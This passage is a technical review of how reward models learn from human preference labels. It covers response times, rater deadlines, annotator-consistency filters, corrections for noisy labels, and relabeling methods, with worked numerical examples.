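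Averaging is less useful if a system has to serve one particular person. Sun, Xu and Wei (*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, 2026) train a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, to predict someone's preferences from a few examples without retraining. They prove that for some people, predictions based on choices alone keep some error no matter how many examples the system sees, and that adding response times removes this error.

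The proof concerns a simplified one-layer transformer that has to convert a person's average choices into preferences using a fixed linear formula. Ordinary logistic regression on the new person's choices could recover their preferences up to a scale factor, so the proof does not show that choices lack the necessary information. The repair also relies on averaging over many annotators who have the same preferences.

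| Data and model | Familiar people, choices only | Familiar people, with times | New kinds of people, choices only | New kinds of people, with times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, simplified transformer | 93.6% | 87.8% | 78.3% | 89.1% |
| Simulated, GPT-2 | 92.5% | 90.5% | 69.4% | 87.5% |
| Human food choices, GPT-2 | 67.5% | 71.0% | 63.1% | 70.5% |

The table shows how often the predictions were right. In the simulations, using response times made predictions much more accurate for new kinds of people but slightly less accurate for familiar ones. The human data came from 42 people choosing between pairs of foods. The last row is for 16 examples per prediction. With four, response times raised accuracy for new people from 58.1 to 60.5 percent.

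### When a deadline moves the boundary

None of these experiments mixed labels from rushed and unhurried sessions. To see the effect of mixing them, suppose a deadline lowers the boundary from 1.5 to 0.6 for the rater with a drift of 0.6.

| Session | Share choosing A | Average decision time | Log-odds ($2av$) | Time ratio ($v/a$) | Product ($2v^2$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhurried | 86% | 1.79 s | 1.80 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
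| Rushed | 67% | 0.35 s | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.72 |

Although the rater's preference hasn't changed, choice-only learning understates it by a factor of 2.5 compared with the unhurried session, and the time ratio overstates it by the same factor. If every label came from a session with the same deadline, either error would only rescale the rewards, which is fairly harmless.

Mixing rushed and unhurried sessions can put answers in the wrong order. Suppose raters compare A with B in a rushed session and C with B in an unhurried one. They prefer A to B with a drift of 0.4 and C to B with a drift of 0.6, so C is the best answer. The time ratios are 0.67 for A and 0.40 for C, which puts A first. Choices alone give the correct order, with log-odds of 0.48 for A and 1.8 for C. But if the drift in favor of A were 1.0, A would be the best answer, and choices alone would still put C first, with log-odds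 of 1.8 for C and 1.2 for A.

A method that pools these sessions therefore has to estimate the boundary separately for each, which it can do by combining the log-odds with the time ratio. Multiplying the two gives $2v^2$, which doesn't depend on $a$, and dividing the log-odds by the time ratio gives $2a^2$. In the rushed session, the division gives 0.72, so $a = \sqrt{0.36} = 0.6$. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* also points out that fitting the choices and the ratio together identifies both preferences and the boundary. Because $2v^2$ is the same for $v$ and $-v$, the direction of the preference has to come from the choices.

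With only a few labels per pair, the log-odds are very noisy, and they are infinite if everyone agrees. A developer could instead train two reward models for each time limit, one on choices alone and one on the time ratio. Their scores should differ by a factor of $2a^2$, and thousands of labels are enough to estimate this one number. Dividing the choice-only scores by $2a$ would then put rushed and unhurried sessions on the same scale.

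The developer has to do this before pooling the labels. If half the labels in the example are rushed, the pooled log-odds are 1.18 and the pooled time ratio is 0.50. Their product is 0.59 instead of 0.72, which gives a drift of 0.54 instead of 0.6. This error is much smaller than the 2.5-fold errors, but recording each label's time limit would avoid it.

The 2026 methods have the same weakness. If boundaries vary, the boundary estimate in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* converges to the lowest one, so the method would apply a boundary of 0.6 to the unhurried labels too. The paper recommends a separate estimate for each observable group, and sessions with the same time limit could form such a group. Sun and colleagues fix the boundary at one half for everyone, arguing that any other value only rescales the preferences. Their system would therefore estimate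 the preferences of a person under this deadline at 2.5 times their actual strength.

All of this assumes that the deadline does not change the drift. If hurried raters look only at the layout, the product measures how much they like the layout. A developer who has randomly assigned time limits can check for this. If the product for the same pairs differs between the rushed and unhurried groups, or if the majority in each group prefers a different answer, the deadline has changed more than the boundary.

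### Reading time before the decision

The ratio requires decision times, but platforms can usually log only the total time on a task, which includes reading. At 250 words a minute, two 400-word answers take 192 seconds to read and two 100-word answers take 48. If raters in both cases then decide in 1.79 seconds with the same preference, using the total time makes the preference between the short answers look almost four times as strong. The reward model would mostly be learning about text length.

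Li and colleagues assume that the reading time is known and is the same for every pair. In their simulations, not knowing it made a negligible difference. Sawarni and colleagues note that a constant reading time is common for images but that it may depend on the text in language tasks.

Sawarni and colleagues also argue that a small mistake in the reading time has only a second-order effect on their method, but this doesn't seem to follow from their loss. Suppose a mistake makes every decision time 10 percent too long. The auxiliary model learns from these times, so its predictions are also 10 percent too long. The difference $t - \hat t$ still averages zero, so the middle term doesn't correct the error, and the fitted reward difference is 9 percent too low. The method protects against poor predictions of the decision time, but not against a systematic error in the recorded times.

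*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* proves that a method can estimate an unknown reading time from the responses if that time is the same for everyone. It leaves varying reading times to future work. With long texts, it may be unclear when the decision begins, because raters form opinions as they read.

### Answers that the deadline cuts off

A deadline can distort the ratio even if no rater hurries. If a platform closes each task two seconds after the rater starts weighing the answers, it loses 32 percent of the labels at a drift of 0.6 and a boundary of 1.5. The share choosing A stays at 86 percent, because in this model quick and slow decisions about the same pair are equally likely to favor A. But the average recorded time falls from 1.79 seconds to 1.05, so the ratio rises from 0.40 to 0.68.

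The effect is larger for weaker preferences. At a drift of 0.2, the platform loses 41 percent of the labels and the ratio doubles from 0.13 to 0.27. If the deadline also lowers the boundary, the ratio rises further.

Accepting late answers and storing their actual times would remove the error caused by the cutoff. Accepting them but recording each one as taking two seconds would remove only part of that error, and the ratio in the first example would be 0.53. Sawarni and colleagues similarly cap very long times in part of their analysis, but they set the cap high enough to keep the resulting error small.

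### Leanings and careless clicks

If the total starts at $z$ instead of zero, the deliberation only has to move it from $z$ to the boundary. The ratio then becomes

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[c]}{\mathbb{E}[t]} = \frac{v}{a} + \frac{z}{a\,\mathbb{E}[t]}$$

The extra term grows as decisions get faster. The rater in the earlier example mildly prefers the short answer, with a drift of −0.3, but starts out leaning toward the long one by 0.4. At a boundary of 1.5, the ratio is −0.07 instead of −0.20, which has the right sign but is too close to zero. In the rushed session, with a boundary of 0.6, the ratio is +2.6 instead of −0.5. The rater picks the long answer 78 percent of the time in that session, so the choices alone already suggest the wrong preference, and the response times make it look even stronger.

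*A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* proves that the extra term disappears if leanings vary randomly from label to label and average zero. Randomly swapping the two answers' positions meets this condition for a leaning toward the left-hand side, but not for a leaning toward long answers. The check that compares products would still reveal the problem here, because the product should be 0.18 in both sessions but is 0.02 in the unhurried one and 3.3 in the rushed one.

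The damage from careless clicks depends on how a method uses response times. Suppose one label in ten is a random click after a tenth of a second, and the rest come from the unhurried rater with a drift of 0.6. The clicks reduce the average choice and the average time by almost the same proportion, so the ratio of choice to time stays at 0.40. A method that uses only choices does worse, because the log-odds fall from 1.80 to 1.53. If the clicks all favor A, like those of the film-watcher when A is on the left, the ratio rises to 0.46.

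A method that weights each choice by its response time is much more vulnerable. With the weights from *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* and a boundary of 1.5, a click after a tenth of a second has a weight of 14, which is 17 times the weight of a choice made after one second. If just 1 percent of labels are such clicks and all favor A, they add 0.14 to the estimated average drift. They also distort the boundary estimate, which depends on the fastest responses. With 10,000 labels and the paper's settings, that 1 percent would lower the boundary estimate from 1.5 to about 1.1.

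A developer would therefore want to remove careless clicks before using these methods, either with attention checks or by looking for long runs of clicks on the same side. A speed filter would also remove the fast choices that reflect strong preferences, which response times are supposed to help with.

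## Response times and filtering in real preference datasets

People usually need minutes to compare two chatbot answers, and platforms tend to record only the total time. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues designed *ResponseRank* for such data, and it uses only the order of the response times. When the researchers tested it on real comparisons of chatbot answers, response times were no more useful than random numbers.

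### Ranking comparisons by speed

The method first sorts comparisons into groups in which response times should be comparable, usually one annotator's comparisons of texts of similar length. It then ranks the comparisons within each group from fastest to slowest, on the assumption that faster choices reflect stronger preferences. Training pushes the reward model to give the faster comparisons larger score differences.

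For a group of two, let $s_1$ be the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's score in the faster comparison, and let $s_2$ be the same difference in the slower one. The probability of the annotator's choices and their order is

$$P = \frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_2} + 1} \times \frac{e^{s_2}}{e^{s_2} + 1}$$

The 1 in each denominator represents an imaginary comparison that has a score difference of zero and always ranks last. Including it trains the reward model to score both chosen answers above the rejected ones. If a group has only one comparison, only the second fraction remains, and this is the Bradley–Terry formula. A developer can therefore include labels without response times as groups of one.

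If the two score differences are 1.8 and 0.2, the probability is 0.40 when the clearer preference was the faster one and 0.13 when it was the slower one. The Bradley–Terry model gives 0.47 in both cases because it ignores speed.

Using only the order of response times could help with deadlines if the developer also groups comparisons by time limit. The developer would then not need to estimate how far the deadline lowered the decision boundary. In the drift-diffusion model, a weak preference under a deadline can take 0.35 seconds while a strong preference without one takes 0.75, so ranking the two together would make the weak preference look stronger. Grouping would not help if the deadline changed which answer people preferred.

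In simulations, *ResponseRank* needed 61 to 83 percent of the data to match the Bradley–Terry model. The gain was smallest when the drift-diffusion model generated the choices and times. In that case, with 50 training comparisons, the reward model predicted 77.7 percent of new choices correctly, compared with 76.3 percent for Bradley–Terry. The simulated annotators worked at very different speeds, and ranking all their comparisons together reduced accuracy to 69.9 percent, well below the accuracy achieved without response times.

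### The test on MultiPref

MultiPref is a dataset of 10,461 pairs of chatbot answers with labels from 227 annotators. Each pair has four labels, two from people with a graduate degree in the relevant subject and two from ordinary crowdworkers. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that annotators preferred different answers in about 39 percent of the pairs, excluding pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference.

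To imitate a typical dataset, *ResponseRank* trained reward models on one randomly chosen label per pair. It ranked the comparisons in four ways: by response time, at random, by whether the annotator called the preference slight or clear, and by how much the four annotators agreed. It then scored the models on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark. The table shows averages over 30 training runs, with 95 percent margins of error.

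| How the method ranked comparisons | RewardBench 2 score |
|---|---|
| By response time | 47.2 (±2.0) |
| At random | 47.7 (±1.7) |
| No ranking (Bradley–Terry) | 52.6 (±1.0) |
| By stated strength | 53.2 (±1.2) |
| By agreement among annotators | 55.6 (±0.9) |

Response times did about as well as random rankings, and both did roughly five points worse than using no ranking. A misleading ranking is harmful because it trains the reward model to exaggerate some preferences and play down others for no reason.

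Response times did better on held-out pairs from MultiPref itself, with 72.4 percent accuracy against 70.9 for Bradley–Terry, but random rankings did almost as well, at 72.2 percent. Bradley–Terry reached 74.2 percent with two passes through the training data instead of three, so the rankings had probably helped only by reducing overfitting. Without the random rankings for comparison, a developer could have concluded that the response times were informative.

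Agreement worked much better, and the extra labels alone don't explain why. When the researchers trained the Bradley–Terry model on the level of agreement, its score rose by only 0.5 points, which could be chance. Ranking by agreement also matched Bradley–Terry's final score with about 30 percent fewer pairs, but each pair needs four labels instead of one, so it would need 2.8 times as many labels in total.

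Agreement would also be a poor guide to strength if a short time limit led all four annotators to make the same mistake.

### What the recorded times included

Faster comparisons had slightly more consensus among the four annotators, but the correlation between response time and consensus was only −0.05 across the dataset and −0.08 for the median annotator. At −0.08, the faster of two comparisons has the stronger consensus only about 53 percent of the time. When the method used response times, it ranked comparisons in groups of at most two, so nearly half of its rankings would have been in the wrong order.

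Response time was much more closely related to text length than to consensus, with a correlation of +0.47 for the median annotator. Longer texts also had slightly weaker consensus, so length explained part of the faint link between response time and consensus. Comparing only texts of similar length weakened that link from −0.08 to −0.05.

The researchers' main explanation is that the recorded times covered much more than the choice. MultiPref's annotators also said how strong their preference was, compared the answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and gave reasons. Answering these extra questions could easily hide differences in decision time. For example, a strong preference might take 0.75 seconds to form and a weaker one 1.79, while the extra questions take a minute, give or take 20 seconds. The stronger preference would then have the shorter total time in only about 51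 percent of cases.

A simpler form might not solve the problem. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) used mouse tracking to follow how people read two answers before choosing one. They reread an answer in roughly half of the trials, most often the one they went on to choose. Some of this rereading may help people weigh the answers, but some may be a final check after they have decided. A careful rater with a strong preference could therefore take longer than a careless rater with a weak one.

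Carelessness may have affected the MultiPref results too. When the researchers ranked all annotators' comparisons together, rankings based on response times did worse than random rankings on the held-out MultiPref pairs. They suggest that some annotators may have been consistently fast and careless, and that the method therefore treated their quick answers as signs of strong preference.

Agreement among four people is also an imperfect measure of how strongly one of them felt, because someone can be certain of an answer that the other three reject. A more direct test would compare each annotator's response times with whether that annotator called the preference slight or clear.

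None of this shows how well the method would work with rushed labels. The researchers used response times from an existing dataset and set no deadlines, so they could not separate the effect of haste from the effects of text length, extra questions and personal speed.

### Removing inconsistent annotators

Most preference datasets have no response times, so developers who want to discard bad labels need another way to find them. Ghafouri and colleagues propose looking for people who contradict themselves. They argue that many labels don't reflect any preference, because people often give an opinion when asked for one, even if they don't have one.

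The researchers suggest four checks for consistency: asking the same question again later, rewording it without changing its meaning, swapping the order of the two answers, or comparing a person's judgments on related questions. For yes-or-no judgments, the score is the share of repeated questions that get the same response. For ratings out of 100, the researchers usually count two ratings within 15 points of each other as consistent.

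The researchers tried the first check on PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot replies out of 100. In 44 cases, the same person gave the same reply, from the same model to the same prompt, scores at least 15 points apart on different occasions. They sorted these cases into four types.

| Type of response | Cases | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the person has no real preference | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
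| Constructed preference: the person forms a view on the spot | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret the answer with caution |
| Measurement artifact: the person misread or misunderstood the task | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's message scored 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference, though not yet settled | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 | Use it for training |

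These counts cover only cases that were already inconsistent, so they don't show that most labels in PRISM are non-attitudes. The sorting also depended on the researchers' judgment of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They classified all 18 inconsistent ratings of greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes, largely because they think nobody has real preferences about small talk. They acknowledge that a missing preference and a very unstable one can produce the same ratings.

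The effects of haste don't all fall under one type. A hurried rater who judges an answer by its opening paragraph might be constructing a preference from whatever is most visible, while one who misses that the answer only repeats the question produces an artifact. Ghafouri and colleagues list time pressure as one reason people rely on superficial features, but they measured inconsistency, not haste.

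Ghafouri and colleagues tested filtering on *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 prompts was, from 0 to 100. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues first compared ratings within three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent. In 16.7 percent of cases, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded version.

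The filter itself used a broader measure. The researchers grouped prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated for each person and theme

$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of the person's ratings within the theme}}{\text{average variance of random sets of the person's ratings}}$$

Each random set has as many ratings as the theme, which must have at least five. A ratio well below 1 means the person rates prompts on one theme more similarly than prompts in general. A ratio near 1 means the theme makes no difference, which the researchers take as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

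They report that the filter flipped 18.6 percent of the majority verdicts on harm and shifted mean ratings by 13.2 points, but their detailed results point to smaller effects. The 13.2 points are the difference between the more consistent half of the annotators, who gave higher harm ratings, and the less consistent half. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by about half as much, 6.6 points.

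The flipped verdicts came from simulations that repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt. Drawing only from the consistent half flipped 17 of the 150 verdicts, and drawing only from the inconsistent half flipped 11. The 18.6 percent appears to be the sum of the two, so keeping only the consistent half flipped 11.3 percent.

Some verdicts would have flipped even if the researchers had kept a random half of the annotators instead. If the share of people who call a prompt harmful ranged evenly from 0 to 100 percent, keeping a random half would flip about six verdicts. The number would be higher if many prompts were close to an even split, and Li and colleagues had chosen borderline prompts. Seventeen is still well above six, but a comparison with random halves would show how much of the change came from removing inconsistent people.

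### Noise or lenient views

A filter that changes verdicts could be removing noise or people who see things differently. Ghafouri and colleagues report that age, education, politics, personality and other traits explained little or none of the variation in inconsistency. They conclude that the inconsistency can't be attributed just to a few bad annotators or to particular groups. In principle, someone with unusual views would also pass a consistency check by giving the same answer every time.

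That defense works for repeated questions, but it is weaker for the inconsistency ratio. Suppose a strict rater and a lenient rater each score ten prompts about self-harm, ranging from worrying to dangerous, and ten harmless prompts about other things. The strict rater gives every self-harm prompt 100 and every harmless prompt 0. The lenient rater gives 100 to the five most dangerous prompts and 0 to everything else. Both follow a clear rule without mistakes. But on the self-harm theme, the strict rater's ratio is 0 and the lenient rater's is about 1.4, which looks worse than random.

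The filter would remove the lenient rater for rating prompts on the same theme differently. Many PluriHarms prompts on the same theme do differ in harm, because Li and colleagues generated prompts at eleven levels of harm. People's average ratings rose with the intended level (a correlation of 0.59), so much of the variation in ratings within a theme could be a reasonable response to the prompts.

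In the real data, people with higher inconsistency ratios tended to give lower average harm ratings (r = −0.65). Leniency and inconsistency therefore shared about 42 percent of their variation, even though demographic and psychological traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as evidence that inconsistency biases the data toward leniency, but the correlation could also arise because the measure counts some lenient people as inconsistent. Either way, a developer who applied this filter would train a stricter chatbot.

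Li and colleagues treat disagreement in the same dataset as useful information. They found that people who had experienced more online toxicity gave higher harm ratings, while men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones. These traits explained only 2.3 percent of the variation in ratings, or 6.9 percent when the analysis included combinations of traits.

Ghafouri and colleagues concede several of these points. A rating that seems backward to them might reflect values they don't understand, and a strict threshold can remove valid answers along with noise. They also leave open whether filtering improves reward models. To find out, a developer could train one reward model on the filtered data and another on the same number of labels from randomly chosen annotators, and test both on careful judgments from new people, including lenient ones.

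### Asking the same question twice

Repeating an identical comparison requires neither response times nor a decision about which prompts should get similar ratings. In the three-day repeat test from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 68 percent of choices matched overall. The match rate was 73.9 percent (34 of 46) for choices people had first called "much better" and 58.6 percent (17 of 29) for those they had called "slightly better."

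If people choose the answer they prefer 80 percent of the time on each occasion, independently, they will match themselves in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 percent of cases. A match rate of 68 percent therefore does not mean that a third of the labels are worthless. On the same assumption, people chose the answer they preferred about 85 percent of the time for "much better" labels and 71 percent for "slightly better" ones. Some people may also have changed from a slight preference to a tie rather than to the other answer.

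The researchers nevertheless built and tested their reward model on only the 291 "much better" judgments, leaving out 382 weaker preferences. They did this because of a difference in match rates that could be due to chance (p is about 0.17, even if each repeat is treated as independent). Weak preferences also carry information about which pairs are close. Discarding them leaves a dataset of unusually clear cases, much as filtering out slow answers would.

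Their reward model predicted 72.8 percent of the remaining choices, which they describe as approaching the 73.9 percent rate at which people agreed with themselves. But a model can exceed that rate. If people choose their preferred answer 85 percent of the time, a model that always identified that answer would predict 85 percent of their choices.

Repeating comparisons can also fail to reveal serious problems. Someone who always picks the longer answer will be perfectly consistent. The film-watcher who always clicks on the left will be too, unless the second session swaps the answers' positions, which will flip every choice.

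Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8 percent of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between, and collecting at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. In a dataset like MultiPref, where annotators gave about 184 labels each on average, 5 percent would be only nine repeats. Even 20 are too few to judge one person fairly. If every annotator had a 68 percent chance of repeating their earlier label, about 7 percent of them would match on half or fewer of 20 repeats by chance, and a strict filter would remove them.

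Repeats are more useful for measuring a whole group. A developer could have some raters judge the same pairs twice without a time limit, and others judge them once with a short limit and once without. If raters in the first group made the same choice both times for 68 percent of pairs, and those in the second for only 60 percent, the eight-point difference would estimate how much the limit changed people's choices beyond their ordinary inconsistency. It would not show which kind of answer the changed choices favored.

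## One rushed dataset treated in three ways

Repeated comparisons can show that a deadline changed raters' choices, but the developer still has to decide how to treat the labels. The dataset in this example is invented, so we know the right answers and can check each treatment against them.

A developer has 10,000 comparisons between a longer and a shorter chatbot answer, with one label each. The platform gave raters a short time limit on 6,000 of them, chosen at random, and recorded which ones. A careful panel with unlimited time would prefer the longer answer in 70 percent of the pairs (the long-better pairs) and the shorter answer in 30 percent (the short-better pairs). In a typical short-better pair, the longer answer has a mistake in its second half.

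| | Rushed labels | Unhurried labels | Rushed raters right | Unhurried raters right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-better pairs | 4,200 | 2,800 | 85% | 85% |
| Short-better pairs | 1,800 | 1,200 | 40% | 75% |

The developer can see which answer in a pair is longer and which labels are rushed, but not whether the longer or the shorter one is better.

### Keeping or discarding the rushed labels

If the developer keeps everything, 54 percent of the labels on short-better pairs are right (0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 75). The log-odds of choosing the shorter answer on these pairs fall from 1.10 for unhurried raters to 0.16. Accuracy across all pairs falls only from 82 to 76 percent, which understates the damage because it includes the long-better pairs. The last stage of training can magnify this damage. With a penalty strength of 0.5, the ideal trained chatbot would multiply the odds of the shorter, better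 answer by 1.4 instead of 9.

Discarding the rushed labels leaves 4,000 labels and brings the log-odds back to 1.10. Random assignment prevents selection bias here, but the estimates become less precise. The standard error of the share of correct labels on short-better pairs rises from 0.9 to 1.3 percentage points. The developer also loses 4,200 rushed labels on long-better pairs that were as accurate as the unhurried ones.

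Discarding only the rushed labels that favor the longer answer, the ones haste could have produced, would raise accuracy to 84 percent on pairs where the shorter answer is better. But it would lower accuracy from 85 to 69 percent on pairs where the longer answer is better, because every rushed label left on those pairs would favor the shorter answer and so be wrong.

### Modeling the pull toward longer answers

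To keep the rushed labels, the developer can add a term to the Bradley–Terry model for the pull that haste exerts toward longer answers:

$$P(\text{longer answer chosen}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_L - r_S + \gamma h)}}$$

Here $r_L$ and $r_S$ are the scores of the longer and shorter answers, $h$ is 1 for a rushed label and 0 for an unhurried one, and $\gamma$ is the strength of the pull. The developer estimates $\gamma$ along with the scores during training, then drops it when scoring new answers.

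This formula recovers only about 40 percent of the preference that haste hid on short-better pairs. It applies the same haste effect to every pair, but in this dataset haste made no difference on long-better pairs. The best-fitting $\gamma$, about 0.64, is therefore too low for the short-better pairs and too high for the others.

A better model also lets haste weaken the raters' response to quality. For rushed labels, it replaces $r_L - r_S + \gamma$ with $s(r_L - r_S) + \gamma$, where $s$ is below 1. This combines attenuation with a directional shift, as the model in *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* does. The fitted values are $s = 0.47$ and $\gamma = 0.92$. On long-better pairs the two effects cancel, since 0.47 × 1.73 + 0.92 is again 1.73. On short-better pairs both favor the longer answer, which ends up ahead by about 0.4, so 60 percent of rushed raters choose it.

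| Treatment | Lead of the longer answer, long-better pairs | Lead of the shorter answer, short-better pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Unhurried raters (the target) | 1.73 | 1.10 |
| Keep everything | 1.73 | 0.16 |
| Discard rushed labels | 1.73 | 1.10 |
| Model with a pull toward length | 1.39 | 0.55 |
| Model with a pull and a weaker response to quality | 1.73 | 1.10 |

The perfect fit in the last row isn't evidence for the model, because the model has two adjustable numbers and only two changes to fit. With only two kinds of pair, the rushed labels also add no information beyond the unhurried ones. They become useful when thousands of pairs with different score differences share the same $s$ and $\gamma$. Some unhurried labels are still necessary, because without them a pull toward length looks the same as longer answers being better.

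### Correcting with a known error rate

The model estimates what unhurried raters would choose, but they are also wrong on a quarter of the short-better pairs. A correction can aim for the panel's verdict instead, if the developer knows how often raters get it wrong. Let $e$ be the chance that a label is wrong, and let $q$ be the share of pairs in which the panel prefers the longer answer. Raters then choose the longer answer in a share $p = (1-e)q + e(1-q)$ of pairs. Solving for $q$ gives

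$$q = \frac{p - e}{1 - 2e}$$

If raters had a 15 percent chance of being wrong on every pair, they would choose the longer answer in 64 percent of pairs. The formula would then return (0.64 − 0.15)/0.70, which is the correct 70 percent.

The rushed raters in the example choose the longer answer 77.5 percent of the time and are wrong on 28.5 percent of pairs overall. Putting those numbers into the formula gives 114 percent, which is impossible. The formula assumes that errors are equally common in both directions, but most of these errors favor the longer answer.

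The developer therefore needs two error rates, $e_L$ for long-better pairs and $e_S$ for short-better ones. The formula becomes

$$q = \frac{p - e_S}{1 - e_L - e_S}$$

which gives (0.775 − 0.60)/0.25, or 70 percent. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, showed how to build this kind of correction into training. Their method replaces the penalty for each label with a weighted combination of the penalties for that label and for its opposite, chosen so that the errors cancel out on average. It works if the two error rates add up to less than 1. Here they add up to 0.75, so the method can handle the 60 percent error rate on short-better pairs.

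They also proved that a simpler method works, which is to weight the two kinds of label differently. A rushed label for the shorter answer would count about 2.6 times as much as one for the longer answer, because the rater chose it despite the pull toward length. This is equivalent to concluding that the longer answer is better only if more than 72.5 percent of rushed raters would choose it, which is halfway between the 60 percent who choose it when it is worse and the 85 percent when it is better. With these weights, the developer can tell which answer is better but not by how much.

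Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, applied the version with one error rate to preference labels. In one experiment they reversed 40 percent of the labels on pairs of film reviews, trained reward models on them, and used those models to train a language model to write positive reviews. The reviews scored 0.78 on average with ordinary training, 0.94 with the correction and 0.99 when the labels were clean. Their method requires an error rate below one half, so it could not handle the rushed labels on short-better pairs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts most real error rates between 5 and 20 percent, but a dataset with an average in that range can still contain a group of pairs on which most labels are wrong.

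Correction also makes estimates less precise. Chowdhury and colleagues found that training on labels with an error rate of $e$ takes roughly $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many labels as training on clean ones, so each label has an information weight of $(1-2e)^2$. On short-better pairs, a rushed label weighs 0.04 and an unhurried one 0.25, so the 1,800 rushed labels carry about as much information as 288 unhurried ones. On long-better pairs, rushed and unhurried labels both weigh 0.49.

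A label that is wrong 60 percent of the time has some value because its opposite is right 60 percent of the time. But the developer can use this only by knowing in which pairs the shorter answer is better, and in this example that knowledge would make the labels unnecessary. If the developer knows the two error rates but can't tell the two kinds of pairs apart, the 6,000 rushed labels are about as useful as 1,320 unhurried ones for estimating how often the longer answer is better.

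### What 200 calibration pairs can show

To estimate the error rates, the developer could draw a random calibration sample of 200 rushed pairs and ask the panel to judge them. About 140 of the pairs would be long-better and 60 short-better. If rushed raters got 36 of the 60 short-better pairs wrong, their estimated error rate on such pairs would be 60 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 48 to 72 percent. Krishna and colleagues needed no slow judgments for their image task because they had images with known labels.

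That interval is too wide for the correction to be reliable. The developer can't even be sure that rushed raters are wrong more often than right on pairs where the shorter answer is better. The corrected estimate of how often the longer answer is better is 80 percent at the lower end of the interval and only 40 percent at the upper end.

With 200 short-better pairs, the interval would narrow to between 53 and 67 percent. The 1,800 rushed labels on such pairs could still be worth anything from about 30 to 800 unhurried ones. To find 200 such pairs, the panel would have to judge about 670 in total.

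If the developer only wants to know how often the longer answer is better, using the panel's verdicts on the original 200 pairs is better than correcting the rushed labels. Those verdicts give 70 percent, plus or minus about six points. A correction is more useful for training, because the developer can apply it to the 5,800 rushed labels that the panel never checked. But *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) warns that methods that rely on estimated error rates can be brittle in reward modeling.

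### Why choices alone can't identify errors

Calibration is expensive, but a developer can't replace it by working out the error rates from the rushed choices alone. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that observing behavior alone isn't enough to separate what people want from the mistakes they make in pursuing it.

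A person can be modeled as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions. An observer sees only the actions. Any reward function is compatible with any observed behavior, because the planner could ignore the reward function and always produce that behavior.

In the invented dataset, rushed raters choose the longer answer on 60 percent of the pairs where the shorter one is better. They may want correct answers but miss the mistakes. They may like long answers and make few errors in choosing. Or they may want the worse answer and usually fail to pick it. With a suitable planner, each explanation predicts the same labels.

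When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't help here, if simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Some of the simplest explanations are absurd, such as that people want nothing and just behave as they do, or that every action is exactly what they want. Reversing both the reward function and the planner also leaves the behavior unchanged, and the reversed explanation is about as simple as the original.

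Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that a sensible account of human wants is more complex than the absurd ones. Human behavior is itself complicated, so the sensible account might be the shortest way to produce it. Their argument might also wrongly count against using simplicity in physics. A "law" that merely lists everything that ever happens would fit all of physics, yet simplicity still seems to be a good guide to physical laws. But even if these objections succeed, simplicity can't be used to distinguish a reward function from its opposite.

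Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, responded by adding assumptions. They assumed, for example, that people plan the same way in similar situations and that the observer already knows what people want in some of those situations. The observer can learn people's biases from those cases and use those biases to infer what people want in the others.

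The experiment used simulated agents that moved around a grid with biases such as short-sightedness or overconfidence. Learning the biases sometimes worked better than assuming the wrong ones, but the neural network that imitated the agents' planning introduced errors that outweighed this benefit. The results therefore support the idea of learning biases more than they support using this network to do it.

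With a calibration sample, the developer can make the same two assumptions about rushed labels. The first is that the panel's verdicts on 200 pairs reflect what people want, which lets the developer count the rushed raters' errors on those pairs. The second is that rushed raters make similar errors on similar pairs elsewhere. Random assignment can't replace the panel, because it shows that haste changed the choices but doesn't identify which choices were mistakes.

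### Relabeling the most doubtful cases

The developer could find the labels most likely to be wrong and pay for new ones, instead of adjusting every label by an average error rate. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) developed a way to do this in *RLTHF*, but for labels produced by a language model rather than by hurried people.

A language model labels every pair, and the developer trains a reward model on those labels. The reward model then scores the pairs it was trained on. If it gives the chosen answer a much higher score than the rejected one, the label is probably right. If the difference is small or negative, the label conflicts with the pattern in the rest of the data. The method automatically reverses the labels that conflict most and sends the next most conflicting ones to people to relabel. It then trains a new reward model on the labels it treats as reliable, repeating the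 human labels to give them more influence, and starts again.

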